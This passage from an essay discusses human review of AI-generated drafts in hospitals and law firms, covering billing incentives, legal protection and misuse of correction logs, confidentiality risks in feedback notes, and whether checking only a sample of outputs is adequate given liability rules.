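How a law firm bills affects how much checking it can afford. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for reviewing an AI draft in the client's case, but generally not for learning to use a tool. A firm-wide audit would probably count as overhead. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps any time it saves, which gives it a reason both to adopt the tool and to check too little.

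### Corrections in court and confidential data

A reviewer may worry that her corrections will be used against her. In the United States, most states give the records of hospital peer-review committees some protection from being used in malpractice suits. A 2005 federal law also protects certain material that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports of errors. Neither protection normally covers the patient's original medical record. It is unclear how courts would classify a log of AI drafts and edits kept in the record software, so a hospital should take legal advice before designing one.

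In a lawsuit, an injured patient could use a log to show that the doctor approved a summary in four seconds, or that the hospital had known about a fault for months. The doctor could use it to show that she had opened the old letters and corrected the draft. But if she expects every rejected alert to count against her, she may start following bad alerts. The panel in the Kenyan trial considered about one red alert in 25 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

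Employers can misuse the records too. Penda ranked its clinicians to encourage them, but another employer could use the same figures in a disciplinary hearing. Reviewers would probably be more candid if, except in cases of recklessness, hospitals kept learning records separate from staff appraisals. But strong protection for these records may make it harder for a patient harmed by a known fault to prove what the hospital knew.

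Feedback logs also contain other people's confidential information. Penda tells its clinicians not to put names or other identifiers in their free-text notes, but when its data team checked the notes for the first study, it still found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 200 notes. A rare disease and a date may be enough to identify a patient even without a name.

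Removing names from legal files often does little to protect confidentiality because the facts themselves identify the client. A lawyer's comment that an email is damaging is also confidential because it reveals her view of the case. Reusing corrections increases the risk. If someone copied a document from the pump lawsuit into a prompt as an example, it could expose the manufacturer's secrets to people working for another client. The lawyer could instead write a general instruction, such as "treat reports of failed tests as relevant even if they don't name the product". The firm could keep the original correction in the first client's file and restrict access to people on the case.

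### Is sparse review good enough?

The main argument for checking only a sample is that the alternatives are often worse. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly wealthy OECD countries. If a physician had to approve every piece of AI advice there, few patients would get any. Hospitals and law firms elsewhere already rely on junior staff, much of whose work nobody checks in full.

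Critics reply that sparse review moves the blame to professionals who can't really check the outputs. A doctor may see 2% of them and be responsible for them all. According to Zhang and colleagues, doctors keep full liability when they use AI, while malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving it. If so, she could have to pay damages herself for an error in a summary she never had time to open, and should at least find out what her policy covers.

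This objection is convincing when a hospital names someone as the approver of 1,000 outputs a day and gives her 40 minutes to review them. The hospital could instead record that she checked 20 of them and that its managers chose to release the rest based on a measured error rate. The people who bought the tool and set the workload would then answer for that choice, whatever share of responsibility falls on the developer.

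Such a record wouldn't override the law. Texas, for instance, requires practitioners to review all the records they create with AI, so checking only a sample isn't enough there. Where sampling is legal, managers who won't sign for the unchecked outputs should pay someone to check every case or have people do the step themselves.
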